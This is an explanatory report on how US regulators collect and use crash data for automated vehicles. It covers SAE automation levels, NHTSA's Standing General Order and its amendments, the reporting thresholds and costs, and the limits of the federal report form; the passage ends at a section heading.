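# Crash reporting for automated vehicles: how regulators use the data and why the automation level matters

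## Automation levels, crash data and what regulators use them for

Public authorities collect records of crashes involving cars that do some or all of their own driving. Companies file some of these records and police officers write others. In the United States, companies report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, under a 2021 order called the Standing General Order. How much a regulator can learn from a record depends heavily on the automation level it lists, which describes how much of the driving was assigned to the machine rather than a person.

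On the afternoon of February 6, 2024, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi and a cyclist collided at 17th Street and Mississippi Street in San Francisco. According to Waymo's account, printed in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024), the car had stopped at a four-way intersection and took its turn after a large oncoming truck went through. Waymo said the cyclist was following close behind the truck, which hid them from the car. Police described the injuries as non-life-threatening, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle injures San Francisco cyclist*. Waymo filed a federal report the next day and later updated the speed and the narrative. The updated version, reproduced online as an *NHTSA SGO crash report* (SGO stands for Standing General Order), gives the speed as 11 mph and lists the automated driving system as in use.

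If an ordinary driver had been at the wheel in the same collision, an investigator would ask whether the driver looked and whether they should have waited for the truck to clear. If the car steered and braked for itself but needed watching, the investigator would also have to ask whether the system detected the cyclist, whether the driver was paying attention and, if not, whether the system's design made inattention likely. The actual Waymo had no driver, so the questions are why the software pulled out when a truck had just been blocking its view, and whether a better system would have waited. The answers matter beyond this one collision because other cars with the same software would presumably do much the same thing at the same junction. A driver's lapse is mostly a matter for the police and insurers, but a regulator can have a software fault fixed in all the hundreds of cars that share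 it.

### The six levels

Regulators take their terms for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016 after its document number, sorts driving automation into six levels according to which driving tasks the person and the system each perform.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
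| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive |

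The most important distinction for crash reporting is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human must supervise at all times, however little steering they do. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is in use, and J3016 uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3, 4 and 5. UN Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the European text of a United Nations rule on Level 2 systems, makes the same distinction by stating that only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task.

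At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to drive again when the system requests it. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 3 crash therefore raises the question of whether the request came in time, which does not arise at other levels. At Level 4, nobody needs to respond. If a feature works only on motorways and the passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

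Some features that people think of as automation do not count toward a car's automation level. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance act only briefly, so they leave the car at Level 0. So does conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to the traffic ahead.

The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as the roads, weather, time of day and speeds. One of J3016's examples is a vehicle confined to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The domain can matter as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. SAE International therefore treats the level numbers as labels and warns against reading them as a ranking.

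Crash investigators can use the operational design domain to distinguish a system that failed at its job from one used where its designers never meant it to work. Use outside the domain is mainly a Level 1 and Level 2 problem. J3016 describes Level 3 and 4 features as designed to prevent use outside their limits, but it includes no such assumption about the lower levels, so a driver may well be able to switch on a highway feature on a city street.

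Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the automation level. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests can conclusively establish the level of an ADS feature, because the level reflects what the designers intended the human and the machine each to do. Bad performance or misuse doesn't change it. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 system is driving is still the standby driver, but is failing in that role. A police officer filling in a crash form at the roadside therefore can't work out the level by looking at the car, or even by watching it drive, so someone has to get it from the manufacturer.

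The April 2021 edition is still the latest that SAE International lists as of December 2026, but a successor is in development. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British standards catalogue marks as current but under review. The German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists a joint ISO and SAE committee draft to replace it, from a project that began in August 2023.

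### Equipped, engaged and intended level

Automation levels apply to individual features, and one car can have features at several levels. J3016 gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking, which its owner can also drive manually. Crash records need to distinguish three levels. The equipped level is that of the systems fitted to the car (the highest, if there are several). The engaged level is that of the system in use around the time of the crash. The intended level is that of the finished product the developer is designing.

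The equipped, engaged and intended automation levels can all differ. A hypothetical car has a Level 2 system for open highways and a Level 3 system for traffic jams, and its maker is developing a Level 4 replacement for both. The car hits a motorcyclist on an open highway with the Level 2 system on. The equipped level is 3, the engaged level is 2 and the intended level is 4. If a form has only one box for "automation level", someone could honestly enter any of those numbers, but entering 3 or 4 would wrongly group the crash with those of cars that were driving themselves.

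Analysts need the engaged level to explain a particular crash, and under J3016 the feature in use determines the level at any given moment. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public page for its crash data, now sorts crashes by engaged level. Its charts used to rely on a field for whether the vehicle was ADS-equipped, but companies had sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and the reverse. The equipped level is still useful for counting how many cars could have had such a crash.

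The intended automation level matters most for prototypes. A developer testing a driverless car usually puts an employee in the driver's seat to intervene. SAE International classifies a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even during these tests, although the supervision makes it look a lot like Level 2. The rule correctly classifies the software, but it is less helpful for predicting how the software would perform alone, because the employee may have prevented crashes that would otherwise be in the data. The rule is also harder to apply when a company sells a system that customers must supervise while promising that a later version won't need supervision, because it is unclear whether "design intent" refers to the current system or the promised one.

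### What regulators decide with crash data

Regulators can use crash records for at least five purposes, which require quite different evidence: opening a defect investigation, ordering a recall, granting or suspending a permit to operate, writing a performance standard, and telling the public how safe the vehicles are.

An investigation can start from a small number of similar crashes. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened one into Avride's automated driving system after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, and struck stationary objects partly in the lane. Only one crash involved an injury, which was minor. In August, Avride recalled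 223 vehicles because earlier versions of its software could change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The remedy was a software update.

Under American law, a recall requires the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect, meaning a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can order a recall, although manufacturers usually file one themselves once an investigation is going against them. In either case, the agency has to connect a pattern of crashes to something in the vehicle, and to do that it must establish from the record which system was driving.

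Permits work differently, because the authority that grants one can also consider whether it trusts the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. KTVU reported that the department did so because Cruise had failed to share footage of the dragging. A performance standard needs broader evidence than either, because it will bind every manufacturer and a run of crashes by one company's cars is weak support for such a rule. The useful figure for informing the public is a comparison with human drivers, which is the hardest to get from crash reports.

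How much a regulator relies on crash data also depends on what it did before the car went on sale. The United States uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), sells it, and is responsible for it afterwards. This applies even to the Cybercab, a Tesla without a conventional, permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified the car itself and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the technical data behind the certification the same day, when the cars were already making commercial trips. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), one particular issue is how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some of the standards did not apply to such a car.

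The European Union, Britain and other countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations use type approval, which means a manufacturer may sell a vehicle type or system only after an authority has examined it against the rules and approved it. UN Regulation 171 is part of the type-approval system. Under type approval, crash reports help check a judgement the authority has already made. Under self-certification, crash reports are often the first solid information the regulator gets about how the car behaves, so gaps in them matter more.

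### Where the data come from, and why a count is not a rate

Regulators have four main sources.

- Company reports come from manufacturers and operators. For a robotaxi fleet they can be prompt and detailed, since the company has the sensor data, but they are also the company's own account of its own crash.
- Police reports cover crashes whoever made the car, and some now have a place for automation. Somvanshi, Tusti and colleagues (2025), in *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes*, drew 4,649 cases with a recorded level or group of levels from Texas crash data for 2024.
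- On-board recorders log what the system was doing. United Nations guidance that GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises would have a recorder for automated driving store the time of each activation and deactivation, each exit from the operational design domain, and vehicle motion and sensor data around a collision.
- Complaints and claims come from owners, injured people and their insurers or lawyers. They can reveal crashes that no other channel picked up, often late and with details missing.

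A company may learn of a crash from data the car transmits, from a customer's complaint, or both. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically can therefore report more crashes than a rival just because it knows about more of them.

The total also combines different kinds of crashes. In July 2026 a passenger car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist was taken to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report Waymo filed. A tally of Waymo collisions involving cyclists would count this crash and the San Francisco one equally, as one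 collision each.

Calculating a crash rate requires a measure of exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Companies reporting under the General Order don't have to give NHTSA their mileage or fleet size, so even a complete crash count wouldn't be enough to calculate a rate. Suppose one operator reports 60 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 30 million miles and the second 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 10, five times as many. Comparisons also need to account for driving conditions, because the chance of a crash over a million miles of city streets at night is very different from the chance over a million miles of dry motorway.

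When NHTSA opened its investigation, Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but a car that changes lanes into other vehicles can have a defect even if the company's incidents per mile are falling. NHTSA did not need a crash rate to investigate that, though it would need one to tell the public whether Avride's cars were safer than human drivers.

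## The US federal order: which crashes must be reported, by whom and when

Before 2021, NHTSA already collected reports of deaths and injuries from vehicle manufacturers, under what it calls early warning reporting, but it could learn very little about automated driving from them. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers filed these reports only once a quarter, and only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect. If a crash killed someone in January and the family made a claim in May, NHTSA would hear of it that summer at the earliest. The reports didn't identify which vehicles had a Level 2 system or an ADS. Low-volume manufacturers didn't have to report injuries, and companies that only operated driverless cars usually didn't have to report anything.

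On June 28, 2021, NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal requests for information from the public, to approve within one business day a new set of reports. In the *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021), NHTSA's chief counsel argued that recent crashes had caused deaths and serious injuries and that following the normal procedure was reasonably likely to harm the public. NHTSA issued the General Order the next day.

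The legal basis is 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), which lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions" by order, without first writing a regulation. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) also cites two 1970s court rulings against General Motors. One held that the safety law is meant to prevent injuries, so NHTSA need not wait for them to happen. The other held that failures caused by foreseeable misuse can support a finding of a safety defect, which is relevant to Level 2 because drivers may foreseeably rely on the system too much.

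According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine. Each violation can cost it as much as $27,874 a day, and the total for a connected set of violations is capped at $139,356,994. The agency can also refer the company to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

### Who has to report

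Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order have to report. In May 2026 there were 106, including car makers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and developers such as Avride. Each company's reporting duty covers vehicles it made, vehicles that carry its automation equipment or software, and any vehicles with an ADS that it operates.

Operators don't have to report Level 2 crashes, so a taxi firm running ordinary cars with Level 2 systems has nothing to file. Private owners don't have to report either. A start-up has no duty under the order until NHTSA adds it to the list, and the agency expects to add about four companies a year.

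### How the rules have changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved filing from a PDF to a web form. The later amendments changed what companies must report. The table compares the original order, the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the current text, identifying each by the month it took effect.

| Rule | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
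| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day, for any involvement | 1 day, for any involvement | 5 days, only if struck |
| Air bag deployment alone | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away alone | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for an ADS; no report for Level 2 |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, all | Monthly, all | Monthly, subject to a $1,000 damage test |
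| Updates | On day 10, then monthly if there is material news | On day 10 for one-day reports; monthly if there is material news | Monthly, for five-day reports only, if listed details change |
| Two companies, one crash | Both report | Both report | One report is enough unless the other company has materially different information |
| Month with nothing to report | Report confirming this | Report confirming this | No report |
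| Maximum daily penalty | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

Industry had asked for much of this. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, recall complaints that towing an automated vehicle triggered a one-day report even when the reason for the tow was unrelated to the severity of the crash. In November 2021 the main car industry association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), proposed replacing the one-day and ten-day reports with a single five-day report, which is roughly what it got in 2025.

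By then NHTSA had its own reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. The deadline required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA told the budget office that duplicate reports had added little and had sometimes confused its staff, who couldn't immediately tell that two reports concerned the same crash.

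In late 2024, Reuters reported that a team working on the presidential transition had recommended abolishing the order. When the Transportation Department kept it, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision but criticised the loss of Level 2 tow-away reports (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025).

Anyone plotting these reports over time has to allow for the amendments. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could simply mean that companies had stopped reporting tow-aways. The narrower rule on vulnerable road users could have a similar effect. For example, a pedestrian might step into the road, causing a car on its Level 2 system to brake and the car behind to bump into it without hurting anyone. The manufacturer used to have to report such a crash within a day because the pedestrian had influenced it. Now it must report the crash only if an air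 bag deploys or someone goes to hospital.

### The current rules, step by step

A company first determines whether there was a crash on a publicly accessible road in the United States. The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle need not have touched anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi was involved if its braking contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did. A near miss doesn't count. On this wording, an emergency stop that injures a passenger doesn't count either if the car hits nothing and doesn't contribute to another vehicle's impact.

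Next, the company checks whether the ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on during that period counts even if the system didn't engage. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so some reportable crashes happen well after the driver has taken over. A report therefore doesn't establish that the system was engaged at impact.

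The company then looks at the consequences. It must file within five calendar days if anyone died, if anyone went to hospital for treatment, if any vehicle involved struck a vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed in any vehicle involved. If the company's vehicle is equipped with an ADS, it must also file within five days if any vehicle involved was towed. Vulnerable road users are all people who aren't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so they include motorcyclists. The five-day rule applies even if another vehicle struck the road user, as in Waymo's Miami Beach crash, described earlier, where another car hit the cyclist.

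The five days run from notice, which can come from any source and in any form, including a customer's phone call, a lawsuit, a news story or data from the car. The company can't wait to verify an allegation before reporting it. The five days start only once the company has notice of both the crash and its serious consequence, so a manufacturer that hears of a minor Level 2 collision in March and learns in May that someone went to hospital would presumably have five days from the May notice. Learning of a crash only from another company's federal report doesn't count as notice unless the company has materially different information to add.

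For less serious crashes, a company must report only if an ADS was engaged. The report is due by the 15th of the month after the company receives notice of the crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of notice on November 12, which requires a report by December 15. The company must report any such crash if it reasonably expects property damage above $1,000. If it expects damage of $1,000 or less, it must report only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says these limits are meant to exclude many crashes in which someone else ran into a stationary automated car.

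A company must update a five-day report if it learns something materially new about any of nine items on the form, such as whether the system was engaged or how badly anyone was hurt. The update is due by the 15th of the following month. Companies do not have to update monthly reports.

### One crash with different facts

Suppose an automated car runs into the back of another car at traffic lights. Nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys, but the collision pushes the other car's bumper into its wheel, and a tow truck takes that car away. The company has five days to report the crash if an ADS was driving, but the manufacturer doesn't have to report it if the car had only a Level 2 system. This table shows how small changes to the facts alter the result.

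| Facts | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged, no ADS fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original crash | 5 days | No report |
| An air bag also deploys in the other car | 5 days | 5 days |
| An ambulance also takes the other driver to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Nobody needs a tow; damage is $3,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Nobody needs a tow; damage is $600 | Monthly | No report |
| Nobody needs a tow; damage is $600, but the other car ran into the automated one | No report | No report |
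| The original crash, 20 seconds after the driver switched the system off | 5 days | No report |
| The original crash, 40 seconds after the driver switched the system off | No report | No report |
| The automated car instead knocks over a cyclist, who is unhurt, and bends the bicycle | 5 days | 5 days |

The difference in the first row is easy to miss. Sidley, a law firm, wrote in 2025 that the tow-away rule hadn't changed, which is true only for vehicles with an ADS.

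Cars with systems at several levels complicate the tow-away rule further, because it depends on whether the vehicle is *equipped* with an ADS, while the monthly rule depends on whether the ADS was *engaged*. If a car that also has a Level 3 system crashes with only Level 2 in use and needs a tow, the literal wording requires its manufacturer to report the crash. The maker of a car with only Level 2 would not have to report the same kind of crash. Tow-away reports sorted by engaged level would then include Level 2 crashes from the first manufacturer and none from the second, even if both had the same number.

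The order follows SAE J3016 in classifying prototypes by their intended level of automation. Avride's cars therefore came under the broader reporting rules for automated driving systems (ADS), even though they had safety monitors.

### The comments on renewal in 2026

Federal agencies need the budget office's approval to collect information from the public, and must consult the public before seeking renewal. NHTSA began this consultation on March 4 with its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which opened a 60-day comment period. The agency received fourteen comments, four from one person. Most supported keeping the order with changes. On May 26 the agency responded to the comments and declined to change anything for now.

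The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked for the largest cut, which was to drop Level 2 from the order altogether. It argued that NHTSA has other sources of defect information and that Level 2 systems are becoming standard equipment. By the 2025 model year, about half of new vehicles were available with a system combining hands-on steering assistance and adaptive cruise control. The association also argued that a reporting requirement covering most new cars should be set by regulation, with public consultation on its terms. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that the technology was still changing. It plans to replace the order with a regulation, which a later section covers. Growth in the number of Level 2 cars makes reporting more expensive, but it also means that a defect could affect many more people, so it is a weak reason to stop collecting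 the reports.

The association also wanted five business days instead of five calendar days. A company that receives notice on a Monday has until Saturday, and the deadline doesn't move to the next working day. NHTSA replied that companies can file early and add details in a later update, and that it had already given them more time by abolishing the one-day report. The agency told the budget office that it often took several days to follow up, so extending weekend deadlines to the next working day would probably make little difference to it in most cases.

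The association had a more substantial objection to the 30-second window, and proposed five seconds to match a United Nations rule on Level 2 systems. NHTSA defended the longer window because it allows for the handover between car and driver and for mode confusion, when a driver is mistaken about what the system is doing. For example, a driver might take control ten seconds before a crash because the system has steered toward a barrier, and a five-second window would miss that crash. The longer window also brings in crashes that had little to do with automation. NHTSA added that a change would make it harder to compare reports with earlier years, but said it would reconsider the window when writing the regulation.

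The association wanted NHTSA to exclude minor crashes because a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a car covered in sensors. Other commenters proposed adding near misses and successful automated interventions. NHTSA rejected both changes, citing its experience with thousands of reports. It said the low-damage "fender bender" incidents it had already excluded are less likely to lead to further action than the crashes it still collects. It accepted that an automated car can contribute to a crash while stationary, but noted that companies must still report the serious ones. But if a robotaxi's software often made it stop in awkward places where other drivers bumped into it, and each bump caused a few hundred dollars of damage, the order would not require the company to report any of those crashes.

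Some commenters wanted independent verification of what companies report. NHTSA thought this would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh, and said it already compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It also refused to add mileage to the reports, because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and did not design it to compare companies.

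The most serious criticism, from Consumer Reports (2026), was that a manufacturer has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it, so one that doesn't collect crash data from its cars can comply without reporting crashes it never hears about. Consumer Reports cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, which the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, had investigated. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed its data-collection programs to transmit crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of a crash in Philadelphia after a month, when the board's investigators contacted it.

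Consumer Reports proposed requiring manufacturers that have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles to find and report crashes. NHTSA replied only that notice already covers information from any source, not just data sent by the car. That definition is broad, but it doesn't require manufacturers to look for crashes. The order may give them a reason not to, since a manufacturer that builds a better crash-detection system has more reports to file and more deadlines it could miss. NHTSA's own checks can catch some unreported crashes, but police and journalists often don't know that a Level 2 system was in use.

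### What reporting costs

NHTSA expects companies to file 9,574 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from an estimated 31,319 hours under the previous version of the order. It breaks the reports down as follows.

| Report | Estimated number a year |
| --- | --- |
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 |
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 |
| ADS, updates | 112 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 |

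The estimate includes 5,425 initial reports for automated driving systems (ADS) and 3,704 for Level 2 systems. Almost half of the ADS reports are monthly ones, which Level 2 manufacturers don't have to file, and the five-day ADS figure also includes tow-aways. The higher ADS total is therefore not evidence that these systems crash more often.

NHTSA allows two hours for each report, shared between an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, at an average labour cost of $126.29 an hour. In 2021 the industry association had called the agency's hourly rate too low and suggested $120. The total comes to about $2.4 million a year across all the companies. (The draft wording for the form itself gives the time as about 30 minutes, and another passage in the same filing puts the reduction in hours at 30,220.5, when the two totals differ by 12,111.)

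The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that counting reports is the wrong way to measure the burden, because a manufacturer has to screen every crash it hears about to find the reportable ones. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early warning rules, though not all involved cars with driver assistance. NHTSA stood by its figures, saying they were averages and that many reports were straightforward. It didn't address screening, and its estimate of two hours per report covers only compiling and submitting it. The true cost is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher for manufacturers with millions of cars on the road. Even so, ten times the estimate would be about $24 million a year, spread over roughly a hundred companies.

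NHTSA's staff must also read the reports. The agency expects them to spend 15 minutes per report on three-quarters of them and an average of two hours per report on the rest, a total of about 6,582 hours a year before any further investigation.

### Whether the approval lapsed

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency can't penalise anyone for failing to answer a request for information that lacks a currently valid control number from the budget office. The order began with a six-month emergency approval from that office. NHTSA applied for a regular approval in December 2021 with *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2021), and the budget office granted a three-year extension on March 6, 2023.

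That approval appears to have lapsed in the spring of 2026. In a March 4 notice, two days before the third anniversary, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May 26, it was requesting "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which it would have had no reason to do if the approval were still in force. However, the agency didn't announce a lapse, and its supporting statement still used the word "extension".

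During a gap in approval, a company that failed to file could argue that NHTSA had no power to fine it, though presumably only for reports that fell due in that period. Reporting continued in practice, since Waymo filed a report on its Miami Beach crash that July. The May notice opened another 30 days of comment before any decision, and as of December 2026 it is unconfirmed whether the budget office has since renewed the approval.

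NHTSA set the order to run for three years from June 2021, and restarted the three years when it amended the order in 2023 and 2025. The current version dates from April 24, 2025, so companies' duties under it continue until April 2028 unless NHTSA changes or replaces it first. A lapse in the paperwork approval doesn't shorten that term, but it can leave NHTSA unable to penalize a company for ignoring the order. A new approval wouldn't extend the order past 2028.

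## The US federal report form: recording the type of automation but not the level

Companies use the same web form for every report under the General Order, whether it is due in five days or the following month. They must complete every field, choosing "unknown" if necessary, and NHTSA publishes most of the answers in monthly data files. One field records the type of automation in use (ADS or Level 2), but no field records the SAE level. If a Level 3 car crashes because its driver was slow to take over, and a driverless taxi crashes because its software misread the road, both companies enter "ADS".

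### The form, group by group

NHTSA shortened the form in June 2025. The table compares the current fields with the previous ones. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines each of the previous fields. The table takes the current fields from California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), a state form that relies on NHTSA's definitions. The template appears to copy the federal form, since it includes fields that NHTSA introduced with the current order, such as "engagement status" and "automation feature version".

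| Group | Current fields | Removed or merged in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Identification number, make, model, model year, operating company, type of driver or operator | Odometer reading, federal exemptions, state and local permits |
| Automation | Feature version, type of system engaged, engagement status, whether the car was within its operational design domain | Whether the car had an ADS fitted; separate system, hardware and software versions |
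| Scene | Time, place, road type, road condition, weather | Posted speed limit, lighting, separate road-surface field |
| Movements before the crash | What the car and the other party were doing, the car's speed | None |
| Harm | What the car hit, worst alleged injury, damaged areas, air bags, towing, seat belts | Whether there was property damage; separate air bag and towing answers for each vehicle |
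| Available evidence | How the company learned of the crash; any recorder data, video, police report or complaint; investigating agency | Police officer's contact details, whether the company was investigating, other companies expected to report |
| Narrative | Free text | None |

The definitions for NHTSA's old form list 137 columns and the California template has 116, but many are only tick boxes for "unknown" or for one corner of the car. In September 2025, three months after the form changed, people who downloaded the new data from NHTSA still got the old definitions.

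NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the fields removed from the form as not critical to safety. Some, such as the investigating officer's phone number, were certainly dispensable, but removing the speed limit is more debatable. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used General Order records of 1,477 ADS crashes to train a model that predicts injury severity. Its predictions of moderate or worse injuries were particularly sensitive to the posted speed limit. The form still records the car's own speed, which matters more to the physics of a collision, but driving 25 mph on a 50 mph road is different from driving 25 mph on a 25 mph street. Researchers can look up the speed limit from the crash location, unless NHTSA has removed the location for privacy.

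Merging the air bag fields also removed detail. The form used to show whether an air bag went off in the automated car or in the other vehicle, but now it shows only that one went off somewhere in the crash.

The movement fields are among the most useful for finding defects. They let an analyst separate crashes like the one in Miami Beach, where the Waymo had stopped, from crashes like the one in San Francisco, where it was crossing a junction. A cluster of reports listing "changing lanes" would be a reason to examine the lane-change software.

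The previous form defines injury categories by treatment. "Serious" covers hospitalisation or emergency treatment, "moderate" covers other medical treatment, and "minor" covers possible injuries that didn't need any. Companies enter the worst alleged injury, so a "serious" entry may have been only a precautionary hospital visit.

### ADS, Level 2 or unknown

In the 2025 definitions, the field for the system engaged has three possible answers: ADAS, ADS and "Unknown, see Narrative". The General Order defines ADAS (advanced driver assistance system) as Level 1 or Level 2, but companies only have to report crashes involving Level 2.

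The company enters the highest-level system in use at any time during the order's 30-second window. Suppose a Level 3 system hands back control 25 seconds before a crash. The driver switches on a Level 2 system for ten seconds, turns it off, and then hits a barrier. The correct entry is ADS, even though a person was driving at impact and the last system in use was Level 2.

The newer engagement status field may help with cases like this. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker of the federal data, shows "Verified Engaged" for some crashes. That would distinguish confirmed use from a customer's allegation, but it still doesn't identify which system was in use at impact.

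NHTSA now sorts crashes in its public charts by the type of system engaged, so a crash with only a Level 2 system engaged no longer counts as an ADS crash just because the car also has a Level 3 system. The sorting is accurate only if the company enters the right type.

NHTSA is working with companies to correct earlier reports that confused ADS with Level 2, but its page doesn't give the number of incorrect reports. Correcting the labels may still leave the data incomplete, because the reporting rules depend on the type of system. A company that wrongly treated its ADS as Level 2 might never have filed reports on minor crashes.

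NHTSA publishes three data files: ADS, Level 2 and "Other". The "Other" file holds crashes for which the company didn't report which type of automation was engaged. NHTSA leaves reports marked "unknown" out of its charts, so the combined total from the ADS and Level 2 charts doesn't include them. NHTSA assigns each crash to a file based on the latest version of its report, at least under a rule it described in November 2023, so a crash can move from "Other" to "Level 2" when the company learns more and updates the report.

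The files described on NHTSA's page in June 2026 cover June 16, 2025 to May 15, 2026. NHTSA estimates 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, which the agency says is consistent with what it has received under the current rules. At that rate, the Level 2 file would contain about 3,400 reports for the eleven months. NHTSA also estimates 5,425 ADS reports a year, but there is no equally good check on that number. Platform Aeronaut counted 2,686 reports, with crashes as late as July 2026, but it includes only vehicles that match the fleets it tracks, so its count is not a total for any of the three federal files.

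### One category for Levels 3, 4 and 5

Suppose a Level 3 car and a driverless taxi each hit a stopped truck on a motorway at 40 mph. The Level 3 system detected a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the driver to take over, but the driver was reading and grabbed the wheel too late. The taxi's software misclassified the truck as a moving vehicle and didn't brake. The two reports could have identical entries for the system type, road, speed, movement and damage.

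Investigators would need different evidence in the two cases. For the Level 3 car, they would want to know when the takeover request came, how noticeable it was and whether the driver was fit to respond. The remedy might be an earlier warning, but that would not help the taxi, which had nobody to warn and needs software that recognises stopped trucks. Someone looking only at the data fields would see two ADS cars running into trucks and could easily assume that both crashes had the same cause.

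The field for the driver or operator provides a clue to the automation level. "None" points to Level 4 or 5, because a Level 3 system needs someone ready to take over. "Consumer" with ADS suggests a Level 3 car, although this inference will no longer hold once private buyers have Level 4 cars. An employee in the car could be supervising a prototype of any ADS level. "Remote" is also ambiguous, because NHTSA's definition covers both people who can drive the car from a distance and those who can only assist it.

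Some researchers have instead inferred the level from the narratives. For *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) searched the text of General Order reports from 2021 to July 2024 for signs of Levels 2, 3 and 4. They found so few crashes outside Levels 2 and 4 that they excluded them. Treating "ADS" as roughly equivalent to "Level 4" therefore probably distorted the totals only slightly for that period. It would distort them more if Level 3 cars became common, and it already makes the few Level 3 crashes hard to find.

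### Who asked for more detail

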